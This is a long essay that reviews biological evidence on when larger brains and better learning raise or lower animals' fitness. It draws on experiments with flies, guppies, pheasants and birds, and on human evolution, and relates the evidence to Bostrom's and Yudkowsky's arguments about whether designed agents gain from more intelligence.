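A large brain raises a female's fitness only if she gains more young by living longer than she loses by having smaller broods. Suppose that living longer lets her produce 13.5 percent more broods, but that each brood is 10 percent smaller. She then leaves about 2 percent more young, since 1.135 × 0.90 is about 1.02. If her broods are 15 percent smaller, she leaves about 4 percent fewer. Without predators, her broods are still smaller but she gains no survival advantage, so the same brain can raise fitness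 in one stream and lower it in another.

A later experiment, reported in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, had mixed results. Large females that survived predators had larger brains for their body size than females that had lived without predators, but small survivors had smaller ones. This may be because predators attack some sizes of fish more than others, or because small and large fish escape in different ways.

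Even the guppies' better performance in learning tests does not show that brain size and cognitive ability are the same thing. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the claim that larger brains had made the guppies better learners, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons. Yet *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept changing, and found no link between brain size and their learning strategies.

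Selection for brain size changed other traits too. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) link larger brains to a more proactive personality, and a bold fish may reach a reward sooner without learning faster. Males with larger brains also had different sexual traits. If these traits made them more conspicuous, predators could have cancelled out any gain from better cognition.

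### Pheasants after release

People in Britain rear pheasants in captivity and release them for shooting. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, could therefore test chicks raised the same way and then see how they fared in the wild. In 2014, the chicks learned that the wells at the far end of a board contained mealworms. In 2015, a new set of chicks learned to choose wells with blue borders over wells with green ones. The researchers then reversed the rule. They scored each chick by how much its share of correct choices rose from its first 15 choices to its last 15.

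At ten weeks old, the birds moved to a roofless woodland pen that they could leave freely. Sixty days later, 76 of the 154 birds in the analysis were still alive. The survivors had been about 30 percent slower to learn the reversed rule than the birds that died. Survivors were slower in both years, but when each year was analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant only in 2014. Learning the original rule quickly improved survival among heavy birds and reduced it among light ones.

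Madden and colleagues suggest that flexibility may have been a handicap because the farm supplied food in fixed places. A bird that stuck to one feeder would eat well and encounter few predators, while a more flexible one might wander off and be caught by a fox. *Nautilus* presents this as the most likely explanation, but the results give it little support. Chicks that were quick to reverse did explore more, yet exploratory chicks were no more likely to die. Among birds that survived the season, the quick reversers visited no more feeders than the slow ones. Higher energy use looks no more promising as an explanation, because fast learners weighed as much as slow ones at release. The researchers found no birds that had clearly starved, but scavengers or predators had eaten too much of the carcasses for them to be examined reliably.

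The measurements are also open to question. In 2014, the researchers counted a bird as dead when it stopped appearing on their cameras. It could have left the area instead, though only one of 30 birds with radio tags had done so. The learning score measured improvement, so a chick that grasped the new rule within its first 15 choices had little room to improve and could score as a slow learner. According to *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, a pheasant's results on related tests have a repeatability of only 0.04 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect consistency. A single test therefore reveals little about how well a particular bird learns.

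Madden and colleagues cite clearer examples of poor cognition bringing an advantage in other animals. Male prairie voles with impaired spatial memory get lost and wander, meet more females and father more young. Female great tits that were worse at solving problems laid smaller clutches but were less likely to abandon their nests.

### Better learners that did well

In most of the earlier studies that Madden and colleagues discuss, animals that performed better on tests also survived or reproduced better. Male African striped mice that escaped quickly from a maze were more likely to survive to the breeding season. Female Australian magpies with higher overall scores on four cognitive tasks had greater reproductive success. Cognitive performance also predicts survival in mouse lemurs, according to *Nautilus*. In spotted bowerbirds, however, a male's results on six tasks were unrelated to his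 mating success.

In an experiment described in *Nautilus* and led by Lisa Evans and Karen Smith of Royal Holloway, bumblebees that learned better had shorter lives. The researchers concluded that enhanced cognitive traits "are not necessarily beneficial to the foraging performance of individuals or colonies". A worker that learns quickly may collect more on a given day but forage for fewer days.

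*How does cognition determine an individual's fitness* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of such studies. It covers 45 studies of 26 species in which researchers tested animals' cognition and then recorded some measure of fitness. These studies reported 211 relationships between the two.

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance went with higher fitness | 48 | 23% |
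| No significant relationship | 149 | 71% |
| Better performance went with lower fitness | 14 | 7% |

If cognition had made no difference anywhere, about 11 of the 211 relationships would still have been significant at the 5 percent level by chance, roughly half in each direction. The 48 positive results far exceed what chance would produce, while the 14 negative ones exceed it by much less. Selective publication could have inflated both numbers. Studies with larger samples were less likely to report an effect, as expected if journals had favoured striking results from small studies. Of the 62 significant results, 43 held only in some cases, such as in one sex or age group, and none of the researchers had registered their analyses in advance.

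Madden and colleagues had planned a meta-analysis to estimate the average size of the effect, but decided that the studies could not support a reliable one. They counted results instead, which gives a trivial effect as much weight as a large one. Of the 211 relationships, 153 came from birds. The survey also left out experiments on animals bred for learning or brain size, so it provides no evidence about the flies and guppies.

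Effects on survival were found more often than effects on reproduction, perhaps because the studies measured reproduction poorly. The best studies counted the young from a single year, although many of the species breed for several. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* adds that most studies last only two or three years and can miss rare events in which cognition might matter most, such as a severe winter. In social species, poor learners may also benefit from good learners' decisions, which reduces the difference between them. *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* argues that tests should resemble the problems an animal faces in the wild, because skill at opening a box of food may have little to do with finding a mate or avoiding a hawk.

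Positive results can also mislead. A healthy, well-fed animal may learn quickly and live long even if learning doesn't help it survive. Breeding experiments largely avoid this problem because they compare whole lines raised in the same way.

We would also expect weak relationships in the wild if selection had already brought learning close to its best level. Suppose an animal's average number of young is 100 − (x − 10)², where x is its learning score. An animal with a score of 10 leaves 100 young, and animals with scores of 9 and 11 both leave 99. A field study would struggle to detect this difference, although an animal with a score of 0 would leave no young at all. Learning is indispensable in this example, but a slight increase from the usual score of 10 brings no gain. Field studies are therefore much better evidence about whether slightly more learning would help these animals as they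 are now than about how valuable learning is as a whole.

### The costs to a designed agent

Laboratory conditions can hide both drawbacks and benefits. Plentiful food hid the flies' drawback, which appeared only when larvae had to compete, while the absence of predators hid a benefit of larger brains in female guppies. The figures therefore cannot be applied to another environment, let alone to a machine, but the three kinds of drawback can still be compared.

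If better cognition required more hardware, a designed agent would take more money and materials to build, and these could have been used for something else. But the agent has no gut to shrink, and a better method of learning may run on the hardware it already has, much as the wasps learned faster with brains of the same size. Drawbacks that come from pleiotropy are the least likely to apply to a designed agent. If the flies aged sooner only because certain genes affect both learning and ageing, a designer who understood the two mechanisms might be able to improve learning without affecting ageing.

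The operating demands of learning apply more directly to machines, since any physical agent needs time and energy to process and store information. Like the starving fly, a machine that is short of power may do better to stop learning.

The risk from better learning does not depend on tissue. An agent that reasoned perfectly could ignore any dangerous options that better learning opened up, but a real one may improve at one skill and not at another. If it abandoned old habits and tried new places sooner but got no better at recognising predators, it could come to harm, as Madden and colleagues suspected their pheasants had.

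## Species and lineages in which brains grew, shrank or disappeared

Experiments on flies and guppies show how better learning affects animals over a few generations. Over millions of years, some lineages have evolved larger brains, and others have lost their brains. Much of the difference depends on how well an animal could get by without learning.

### When learning beats a fixed habit

Suppose an animal has to choose between two foods every day. The right choice provides 10 units of energy and the wrong one provides none. An animal that learns chooses correctly 90 percent of the time but uses 1 unit a day on learning, so it averages 8. An animal with a fixed habit uses no energy on learning. If its habit is right 85 percent of the time, it averages 8.5 and does better than the learner despite making more mistakes. If the habit is right only 60 percent of the time, it averages 6 and does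 worse.

More generally, let r be how often a learner chooses correctly, f how often a fixed habit is right, v the value of a right choice and c the cost of learning. Learning is better when

r − f > c / v

In the example, c / v is 0.1, so the habit does better whenever it is right more than 80 percent of the time. Higher stakes favour learning. If a right choice brought 100 units and learning still took 1, the learner would average 89 units, while a habit that is right 85 percent of the time would average 85.

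Change can favour learning, as biologists have long held, but it can also select against it (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016, *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*). If the better food stays the same for thousands of generations, selection can build in the right preference. If it switches between generations, an inherited preference will often be wrong, and learning helps. But if it switches at random every day, what an animal learned yesterday doesn't help it choose today. The learner is then right half the time and does worse on average than an animal that always eats the same food. David Stephens, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Minnesota, therefore distinguishes how often the best action changes from how reliably experience predicts it.

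An animal can respond to change without learning. Kawecki gives the example of birds that begin courtship as the days lengthen in late winter. Day length has predicted spring for as long as there have been birds, so selection could make the response innate. But Clark's nutcracker, which buries seeds in autumn to eat in winter, can't inherit knowledge of where it put them, so it has to learn. It can memorise several thousand hiding places.

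The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2012) describes the problem more abstractly in *Adaptive plasticity*. He considers an organism whose environment can be in several states, each requiring a different response. His "environmental complexity thesis", as Seth quotes it, is that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. But complexity matters only when it changes what the agent should do. A beetle gains nothing by telling apart the patterns of the leaves fluttering above it if it should do the same thing under all of them.

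### A memory with ten slots

Most theorists have held that learning evolves only if the environment changes between generations and stays fairly predictable within a lifetime. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, agree that predictability within a lifetime is necessary but reject the need for change between generations. Even if parents and offspring face identical conditions, an animal may meet more kinds of situations than its inherited responses can cover.

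Their model animal has a limited number of memory slots. Inborn responses fill g of them, and the rest are free for learning. Its average payoff is

W(g) = P_I · C + (1 − P_I) · [P_L · L + (1 − P_L) · U]

P_I is the chance that the animal has an inborn response to the situation it meets, and P_L is the chance that it remembers a learned response if it has no inborn one. C, L and U are the payoffs from an inborn response, a learned response and a guess. Learned responses fade if the animal does not use them for a while.

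Suppose an animal has ten slots, and forgets a situation that has not come up in the last ten steps. An inborn response earns 10, a learned one 9 and a guess 5. The table compares an animal that uses every slot for inborn responses with one that uses every slot for learning.

| Environment | All inborn | All learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 situations, in random order | 10 | 7.6 |
| 100 situations, in random order | 5.5 | 5.4 |
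| 100 situations, five at a time for long stretches | 5.5 | 8.6 |

With only ten situations, inborn responses cover them all. With 100 in random order, neither animal does much better than guessing, because the learner usually forgets a situation before meeting it again. The learner does better than the other animal when there are many situations but only a few occur at a time. Dridi and Lehmann find that the best share of memory to give to learning generally rises with the number of situations, although it depends on how they come up. Mery's flies also evolved better learning when the same fruit was good in every generation, so change between generations does not seem necessary in practice either.

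### Tests with flies and beetles

Dunlap and Stephens (2009) remarked in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that researchers knew a lot about the mechanisms of learning but had few hard facts about how learning evolves. Aimee Dunlap had been testing Stephens's account on fruit flies for her doctorate, which he supervised.

*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä 2009) describes a 30-generation experiment that varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how fixed the best action was. The combination of the two determined whether the flies evolved to learn. The food example suggests why neither is enough on its own. A habit that is right 95 percent of the time averages 9.5, while a learner that never makes a mistake averages only 9. More reliable experience favours learning only where habits are wrong often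 enough for a learner to do better.

Dunlap also tested whether evolution shapes what animals learn easily. In the 1960s, the psychologist John Garcia had shown that rats readily associate a taste with illness but do not associate a light with it. Dunlap kept flies for 40 generations in environments where either a smell or a colour was a reliable sign of quinine, the bitter substance that Mery also used. The flies evolved to learn better about whichever of the two had been reliable in their environment. In *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), a university news release, Stephens distinguishes this method from artificial selection. Kotrschal and colleagues chose which guppies would breed by weighing brains, whereas Dunlap and Stephens set up environments and checked whether selection favoured the learning they had predicted.

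The improvement was therefore fairly specialised. Mery and Kawecki's flies did improve at two quite different tasks, but both involved linking a smell to something unpleasant. Neither experiment produced flies better at learning in general.

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report that there are still few direct tests of this kind. Comparisons between living species are more common, but they require assumptions about past environments that nobody can check.

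Work on seed beetles shows that reliable information can help an animal learn within its lifetime. The beetle *Callosobruchus maculatus* lays its eggs on beans, and its larvae do badly when they share one. In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025) gave females five chances to find a patch of clean beans beyond some infested ones. Before each attempt, some females encountered clean beans, an accurate sign of what was available. Others encountered heavily infested beans, which were misleading, or no beans at all. The females with accurate information learned the way to the clean patch faster and chose better places for their eggs.

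Better egg-laying also protected larvae with harmful genes. Caddy and colleagues estimate that accurate information reduced the strength of natural selection by 30 percent. Their model predicts that harmful genes could build up unnoticed over many generations in a predictable environment. Learning well would not harm any individual beetle, but the population could be at a disadvantage if it later had to live where learning helped less. These predictions are less certain than the behaviour observed in the dishes.

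### Barnacles, tapeworms and clams

Barnacles of the genus *Sacculina*, which are parasites of crabs, have a brain only while they are looking for a host. According to Nautilus, the free-swimming larva develops a small brain that lets it recognise a suitable crab and explore the crab's body for a good place to attach. A male must find a crab that already carries a virgin female. After attaching, the female larva turns into something like a syringe and injects a mass of cells into the crab. She then has no brain and resembles a system of roots with reproductive organs. The ancestors of *Sacculina* were free-living barnacles that kept their brains as adults.

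The barnacle larva makes one choice on which its whole future depends. After that, the crab does the feeding and moving, so the adult barnacle has almost nothing left to decide. Omohundro's robot had reason to improve its chess because it would benefit in every later game, but the barnacle has almost no later decisions in which to use greater intelligence.

Other parasites have followed a similar course over evolutionary time. Tapeworms descend from free-living worms and became simpler as they adapted to life inside a host. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites that live in water, descend from animals like jellyfish. They have lost many of the genes involved in making nerves, and retain at most a very simple nervous system. Some animals that are not parasites have also evolved smaller or simpler brains. Clams and oysters lost the heads of their ancestors, snail-like animals that grazed on the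 sea floor. Fairy shrimp have simpler brains than their ancestors did.

The main weakness of the argument from rarity is that selection may have had no way to produce a larger brain. These losses avoid that weakness because the ancestors of *Sacculina* and oysters already had brains, and their descendants evidently did well enough without them.

The brains may have been lost without having become a burden. Once an animal stops using an organ, mutations that damage it no longer reduce the animal's fitness, so the organ can decay even if it takes very little energy to maintain. The losses show that even modest cognition can stop being worth keeping. But none of these ancestors was highly intelligent, so the losses are not examples of an animal like a crow or an ape losing most of its intelligence.

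### Koalas, shrews and sea squirts

Koalas are closer to such a case, although the evidence is thinner. Their brains are smaller and smoother than those of kangaroos and wallabies, and use less energy. Their main food, eucalyptus leaves, is toxic and low in nutrients, so they have little energy to spare. They sleep for up to 22 hours a day and seldom come down to the ground. Ken Ashwell, an evolutionary neuroscientist at the University of New South Wales, told *Nautilus* that this way of life makes very few cognitive demands, and that nobody had formally tested koalas' cognition. Their reputation for stupidity is therefore based on their anatomy and inactivity, and they may be capable of more than they show, because they have little reason to do anything difficult.

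According to Nautilus, certain kinds of shrew, mole and stoat lose up to a quarter of their brain size in autumn and regain it in spring. Biologists call this Dehnel's phenomenon. While their brains are smaller, the animals do worse on cognitive tests but need less food. If a shrew's brain takes a tenth of its energy and a smaller brain uses proportionately less, shrinking it by a quarter would save 2.5 percent of the shrew's food, or two and a half days' worth over a 100-day winter. Saving energy is a much more plausible explanation than gradual decay through mutation, which cannot account for a brain that grows back. It implies that the brain size that serves an animal best can change with the season.

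The sea squirt is the most famous example of an animal that gives up its brain, but it grows a larger one in its place. The larva swims like a tadpole until it finds a place to settle, then digests much of its brain during metamorphosis as it develops the new one. Most accounts leave out the new brain and say that the adult lives without one. Bostrom says only that the animal digests part of its brain, which is accurate, but he uses it to illustrate how an agent may prefer less cognition. The adult's larger brain makes it a poor illustration, and *Sacculina* fits his point much better. The larger brain does not show that adult sea squirts are cleverer than larvae, since an animal fixed to a rock may use its nerve cells mainly to run its body.

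### Robin's oysters and turtles

Eugene Robin, a physiologist at Stanford University, argued in a 1973 essay, "The Evolutionary Advantages of Being Stupid", that people rank intelligence highest among traits because they happen to have it. Traits and environments keep changing, so a trait that helps a species at one time may harm it at another. As Life Lines' *Is there an evolutionary advantage to being ‘stupid’?* (2017) recounts, Robin borrowed the writer Isaac Asimov's question of whether a man or an oyster is fitter. If water covered the whole Earth, oysters would do better.

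Robin's main example was diving. A brain needs a steady supply of oxygen, so a diving mammal with a small brain for its body can stay underwater longer. Robin studied turtles that can dive for more than a week. During a dive, their brains become less active and produce energy without oxygen. Turtles have existed for more than 200 million years, though they may be stupid by human standards.

The sperm whale dives very deep and has the largest brain of any animal, but its brain is tiny compared with its body, which holds an enormous store of oxygen. The whale therefore doesn't contradict Robin's point about relative size. The long survival of turtles is weaker evidence, because many small-brained groups that lived alongside the early turtles are extinct, and turtles' shells may also have helped them survive.

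Asimov's question can't be answered without specifying the environment, because fitness depends on it. Robin's flood shows that intelligence is not an advantage in every environment, but it doesn't show how an animal should be equipped if it cannot know whether the next change will be a flood or a drought. Robin wrote that it might sometimes be more useful "to be simple rather than complex or to be general rather than specialized". These two preferences can conflict, since learning is one of the main ways an animal can be general, and only a fairly complex animal can learn.

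### Larger brains in unfamiliar and variable places

Versatility helps little when conditions stay the same. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* compares animals to airline passengers. Those with only a carry-on bag get all the taxis while those with three suitcases are still waiting for their luggage, but the heavy packers are better off in very unpredictable weather. Chimpanzees in Uganda often reach a grove of fruit trees to find that local monkeys have already stripped it. The chimpanzees have brains twice the size of the monkeys' and can eat termites or the monkeys themselves instead, but the competition still severely limits their numbers. If a sudden climate change killed the fruit trees, the monkeys would suffer more than the chimpanzees.

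Bad years can shrink a population even when its average growth rate is positive. Suppose a specialist population multiplies by 1.6 in good years and by 0.5 in bad ones, in alternation. The average is 1.05, but after one good year and one bad year the population is only 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 times its original size. A flexible species that multiplies by 1.02 every year will outlast it. If larger brains help animals find other food in bad years, they can therefore be worth having even if they slow population growth in good years. Biologists call this the cognitive buffer hypothesis.

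By releasing birds in places where they had never lived, people have unintentionally tested whether larger brains help animals cope with new environments. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), the ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 such introductions. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. They also tended to invent more new ways of feeding, which suggests that they succeeded by adjusting their behaviour. Research mentioned in *Nautilus* likewise found that bigger brains helped birds survive in cities. In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (2007), Sol and other colleagues compared 236 species and found lower adult mortality among those with relatively large brains.

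A later study complicates the link between large brains and variable environments. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero, in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (2017), found that environmental variation affected the population sizes of larger-brained birds less. But they also found that the larger brains had often evolved before the birds moved into variable habitats. Large brains may therefore have helped birds colonize these habitats more often than they evolved in response to them.

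*Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (Fristoe and Botero, 2019) reports that the harshest and most changeable places contain birds with unusually small brains as well as ones with unusually large brains. Many of the small-brained birds have large bodies, produce many young and eat food that is hard to digest but always available. A bird that can live on conifer needles, for example, does not have to work out where to find food in a blizzard. Even in conditions that seem to require intelligence, birds can survive by digesting such food and producing many young instead.

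### How researchers make such comparisons

Large animals have large brains for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Researchers therefore estimate the typical brain size for each body size and measure how far each species departs from it. Suppose a typical 100-gram bird has a 2-gram brain and a typical 200-gram bird has a 3-gram brain. A 100-gram species with a 2.4-gram brain and a 200-gram species with a 3.6-gram brain then both have brains 20 percent larger than expected. This adjustment removes the effect of body size but does not make brain size a measure of cognitive ability, as the dispute over the guppies showed. A species may also have a large brain for its body size because its body shrank.

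Related species resemble each other because they share ancestors. Suppose researchers compare 20 species of parrot with 20 species of quail and find that the parrots have larger brains and live longer. Both differences may have arisen only once, when the ancestors of the two groups diverged, so the 40 species may provide only one independent comparison. The parrots might live longer for another reason, such as being able to fly out of reach of predators. Statistical methods based on the family tree allow for shared ancestry by giving more weight to changes that occurred separately in many branches. They cannot account for every other difference between species, and they depend on having the right tree.

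Slow reproduction raises a harder problem, because large brains may cause it. A large brain takes a long time to grow, and animals with large brains tend to have longer pregnancies and fewer young. Suppose that a larger brain reduces the yearly deaths in a population of 100 from 20 to 15, but also reduces the number of young that join the adults from 25 to 12. The small-brained population grows to 105 in a year, while the large-brained one shrinks to 97. A researcher who compares only species that breed at the same rate will see fewer deaths among the large-brained ones and conclude that large brains help. They do reduce deaths, but the comparison leaves out the larger drop in the number of young.

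Path analysis deals with this by estimating the direct effect of brain size on survival separately from its indirect effect through slow breeding. The researchers must specify in advance which traits affect which, so the results depend on whether they have the causes in the right order.

### Brain size and extinction in mammals

In *Brain size predicts the success of mammal species introduced into novel environments* (2008), Sol and colleagues found that mammals with relatively large brains, like large-brained birds, were more likely to establish themselves in new places. But in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (2016), a path analysis of 474 species, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues found that relatively large brains went with a greater risk of extinction. The increase came through longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters.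 They found no direct effect of brain size across mammals as a whole, although among primates larger brains were also directly associated with higher risk.

The two results are compatible. An introduction succeeds if a few animals in an unfamiliar place find food, avoid predators and start breeding. Extinction risk today depends heavily on hunting and habitat loss, and slow-breeding populations take a long time to recover from either. Apes may be very good at finding new food and still breed too slowly to replace those killed by hunters. Extinction risk under these pressures is also a poor guide to how large brains affected survival before people were so numerous.

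### "Almost any goal" and "a wide range of situations"

Bostrom applies his convergence thesis to a wide range of final goals and situations, and animals provide much more evidence about the situations. Natural selection favours reproduction in all of them, yet the value of a brain varies from nothing for an adult *Sacculina* to a great deal for a bird in a new country. An agent's goal is therefore not enough to determine how much intelligence it should want. For a machine whose goal is to make paper clips, the answer would also depend on whether fixed routines could make them almost as well in the place where it worked.

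The tapeworm also weakens the defence that intelligence becomes valuable once a goal is unbounded. Reproduction, if we treat it as a goal, is unbounded too, yet some tapeworms lay hundreds of thousands of eggs a day in one of the most uniform environments on Earth, where they would have nothing to plan for even if they could plan. Bostrom's special case applies only when the goal can absorb unlimited resources and thinking helps to get them in the surroundings.

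Parasites make up a large share of animal species, so if we count situations by species, we include many in which a brain does little. But lineages adapt to the places they live in, and those that rely on habits persist mainly where habits work. A tapeworm's success in the gut is therefore little evidence of how it would do elsewhere, and in a forest it would soon die. An agent that must move between unfamiliar places is more like the birds that people released abroad, for which larger brains were an advantage.

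An agent may also be able to choose or change its situation instead of improving its mind. The gardener could take a course on forecasting frost, but with a heated greenhouse she would hardly need a forecast. The more easily an agent can make its surroundings predictable, the less it gains from being able to predict them.

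## The human brain: late, expensive and then dominant

Both sides of the dispute cite humans. Humans have large brains and now dominate the planet, which enthusiasts take as proof of what intelligence can do. Sceptics reply that life existed for billions of years before humans appeared, and that no other living species has comparable intelligence.

### What the brain uses

An adult's brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest, according to Gavrilets and Vose in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*. Per unit of weight, it uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. The figure of two thirds given in the 2011 online dispute is more than three times the adult share, though it fits a young child better. Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain's share of resting energy use peaks in childhood at about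 66 percent.

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which the guppy experiment tested, to explain how humans could support such a large brain. A human at rest uses about as much energy as other mammals of the same weight, so if the brain uses more, another organ has to use less. Human guts are unusually small, and Aiello and Wheeler argued that richer food had allowed them to shrink. The guppies fitted this pattern, but Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) examined 100 mammal species and found that those with larger brains did not generally have smaller guts. A species can also support a larger brain by eating more, moving more efficiently or breeding more slowly. The simple form of the hypothesis, in which the gut has to shrink, looks wrong for mammals in general, though it may describe part of what happened in humans.

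A large brain also takes years to grow and fill with skills, while others feed the child. The economist Arthur Robson, in a 2001 article quoted by Econlib (2005), argued that hunter-gatherers could not have recovered this investment if they had died as young as chimpanzees do. In a hypothetical example, a child eats 20 units of food more than it gathers before it grows up, and then produces a surplus of 1.5 units a year. An adult with a 10 percent chance of dying each year lives about 10 more years on average and gives back only 15 units. With a 4 percent chance, the adult lives about 25 more years on average and gives back 37.5 units. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that very dangerous environments reduce the value of intelligence because animals there have less time to benefit from learning. This is also why the agent with less than 87 hours had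 no reason to study.

### What made it worth having

One explanation for the human brain's size is that people had to outwit each other. According to this "Machiavellian intelligence" or "social brain" hypothesis, rivals evolved larger brains that made them ever better at deceiving, manipulating and forming alliances. Gavrilets and Vose tested whether this could work by simulating populations of 50 to 150 individuals. Males in the model learn social strategies from each other and use them to win contests for mates. Some genes control how easily a male learns a strategy, and others control how many his brain can hold. Both abilities reduce his chance of surviving to adulthood.

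For thousands of generations in the model, almost nothing happens, because a male benefits only if he can both learn easily and store what he learns. Eventually the two abilities happen to occur together for long enough to bring an advantage, and both then increase rapidly for 5,000 to 10,000 generations. The drawbacks of a large brain then stop learning ability from rising further, well short of its maximum. Storage capacity, however, comes close to the limit that Gavrilets and Vose set in advance, so we can't tell where the drawbacks alone would have stopped it.

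The size of the mating reward also matters. In one set of runs, Gavrilets and Vose reduced the number of females that the most successful male could mate with from 20 to 5. Average learning ability fell from 0.36 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and average capacity fell from 57 strategies to 47.5.

An arms race of this kind can make intelligence worthwhile for each individual without making anyone better off. Suppose two males compete for six matings and get three each if their brains are equal. A male with a larger brain than his rival wins all six, but having the larger brain reduces his expected matings by one in either case. If only one male has it, he gets five and his rival gets none. If both have it, they get two each. Each male does better with the larger brain whatever his rival has, yet both would do better if neither had it than if both did. Bostrom's sand-counting machine would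 gain nothing from intelligence in this way unless it had rivals.

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner reached a different conclusion in 2018 with a model of how a growing body divides its energy between the brain and other tissues. The model produced adults with brains and bodies of human size when 60 percent of the challenges they faced were ecological, such as getting food from a difficult environment, 30 percent involved cooperation, and 10 percent involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals, the driving force in Gavrilets and Vose's model, seemed unimportant. Both models show what could have happened under their assumptions. Gavrilets and Vose say that theirs does not explain why only the human lineage went through such an increase in brain size.

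Changeable climates may be part of the ecological explanation. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that general intelligence evolved to deal with new problems. They cite European pollen records, which show forest and cold steppe repeatedly replacing each other over the past million years, and report that the largest increases in human brain size coincided with the largest swings in climate. But other mammals lived through the same swings, and only some evolved larger brains.

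Chiappe and MacDonald respond to the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that general-purpose mechanisms are weak because "jacks of all trades are masters of none". They agree that specialised mechanisms are best for problems that stay the same over many generations, which the model with ten memory slots also implied. But a specialised mechanism can't evolve for a problem that no ancestor faced.

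### Culture as a multiplier

Humans had brains of modern size by about 300,000 years ago, but they did not become dominant at once. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that there were fewer than 10 million people before farming. There are now about 8 billion, although human brains have stayed the same size or shrunk slightly over the past 35,000 to 50,000 years, according to Gavrilets and Vose. So larger brains cannot explain the recent population growth. But people had accumulated more knowledge, tools and crops, and had found ways for strangers to work together.

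A simple calculation shows how culture multiplies the value of intelligence. Let a group have N members who each invent x techniques per generation, and let the group forget a share q of its techniques in the same time. Its stock of techniques settles at

S = N · x / q

If 100 people each invent 0.1 techniques per generation and the group forgets half of its stock each generation, it ends up with 20 techniques. If it forgets only 5 percent, it ends up with 200. Doubling everyone's inventiveness adds 20 techniques in the first case and 200 in the second, so intelligence is worth ten times as much to the group that remembers well. A good memory is also worth more to a more inventive group. Intelligence and memory are therefore complements, as study and the machine were for the agent with plenty of time.

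If only one member in each generation is twice as inventive as the rest, the stock of techniques rises by just 1 percent in either group, and everybody shares the gain. A member of average ability who can learn all 200 techniques is much better equipped than a brilliant one who knows only 20. For an individual, access to what others know may therefore be more useful than a better mind. Bostrom's exception for agents who can get reliable advice rests on the same idea.

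In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers what this implies for further gains in intelligence. Better individual brains explain only part of why humans, unlike chimpanzees, have been to the moon. Population size, speech and writing also contributed. Perhaps humans crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge, and nobody can gain as much by crossing it again.

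Yudkowsky replies that even chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that humans are near the limit of what communication could achieve, since people cannot copy a complete skill from one mind to another. His first reply seems right, so nobody can divide the credit neatly between brains and culture. But it does not show that the next increase in individual intelligence would bring a comparable gain.

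A large group can lose to a more skilled individual, as a 1999 chess game illustrates. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote. A typical move received about 5,000 votes. Yudkowsky judges that the team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won in 62 moves. He had been reading the team's online discussions, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that this weakens the evidence. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players, so his win doesn't show that individual skill beats culture.

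### Mayr and Sagan on rarity

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan disagreed about how rare intelligence is when they debated whether astronomers should search for radio signals from other civilisations. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), Mayr estimates that as many as 50 billion species may have lived on Earth, of which only one became intelligent enough to build a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently dozens of times.

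Mayr offers two possible reasons why high intelligence is rare. Natural selection may not favour it at all, or it may be extraordinarily difficult to acquire. As an example of the second, he suggests that the human brain could not grow so large until mothers had stopped living in trees and had their arms free to carry helpless babies. Only the first reason supports the evolutionary argument, because the second implies that most evolutionary paths cannot lead to high intelligence.

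Sagan answered that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr replied that life on Earth refutes this, since bacteria, fungi and plants never became smart. Sagan's claim is the useful one because it sets aside whatever an organism gives up to be smart. Bacteria cannot refute it, because a bacterium could not support a brain, so other things are never equal for it. They do count against the claim that intelligence is worthwhile for every organism, but Sagan had not made that claim.

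Sagan also argued that evidence from Earth alone doesn't support Mayr's conclusion. If we can generalize from one planet, then a planet with many species produces a technological one well before its star dies. If we can't, we can't apply Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion to other planets either. Mayr also counted related species as independent cases, as the simple comparison of parrots and quails did.

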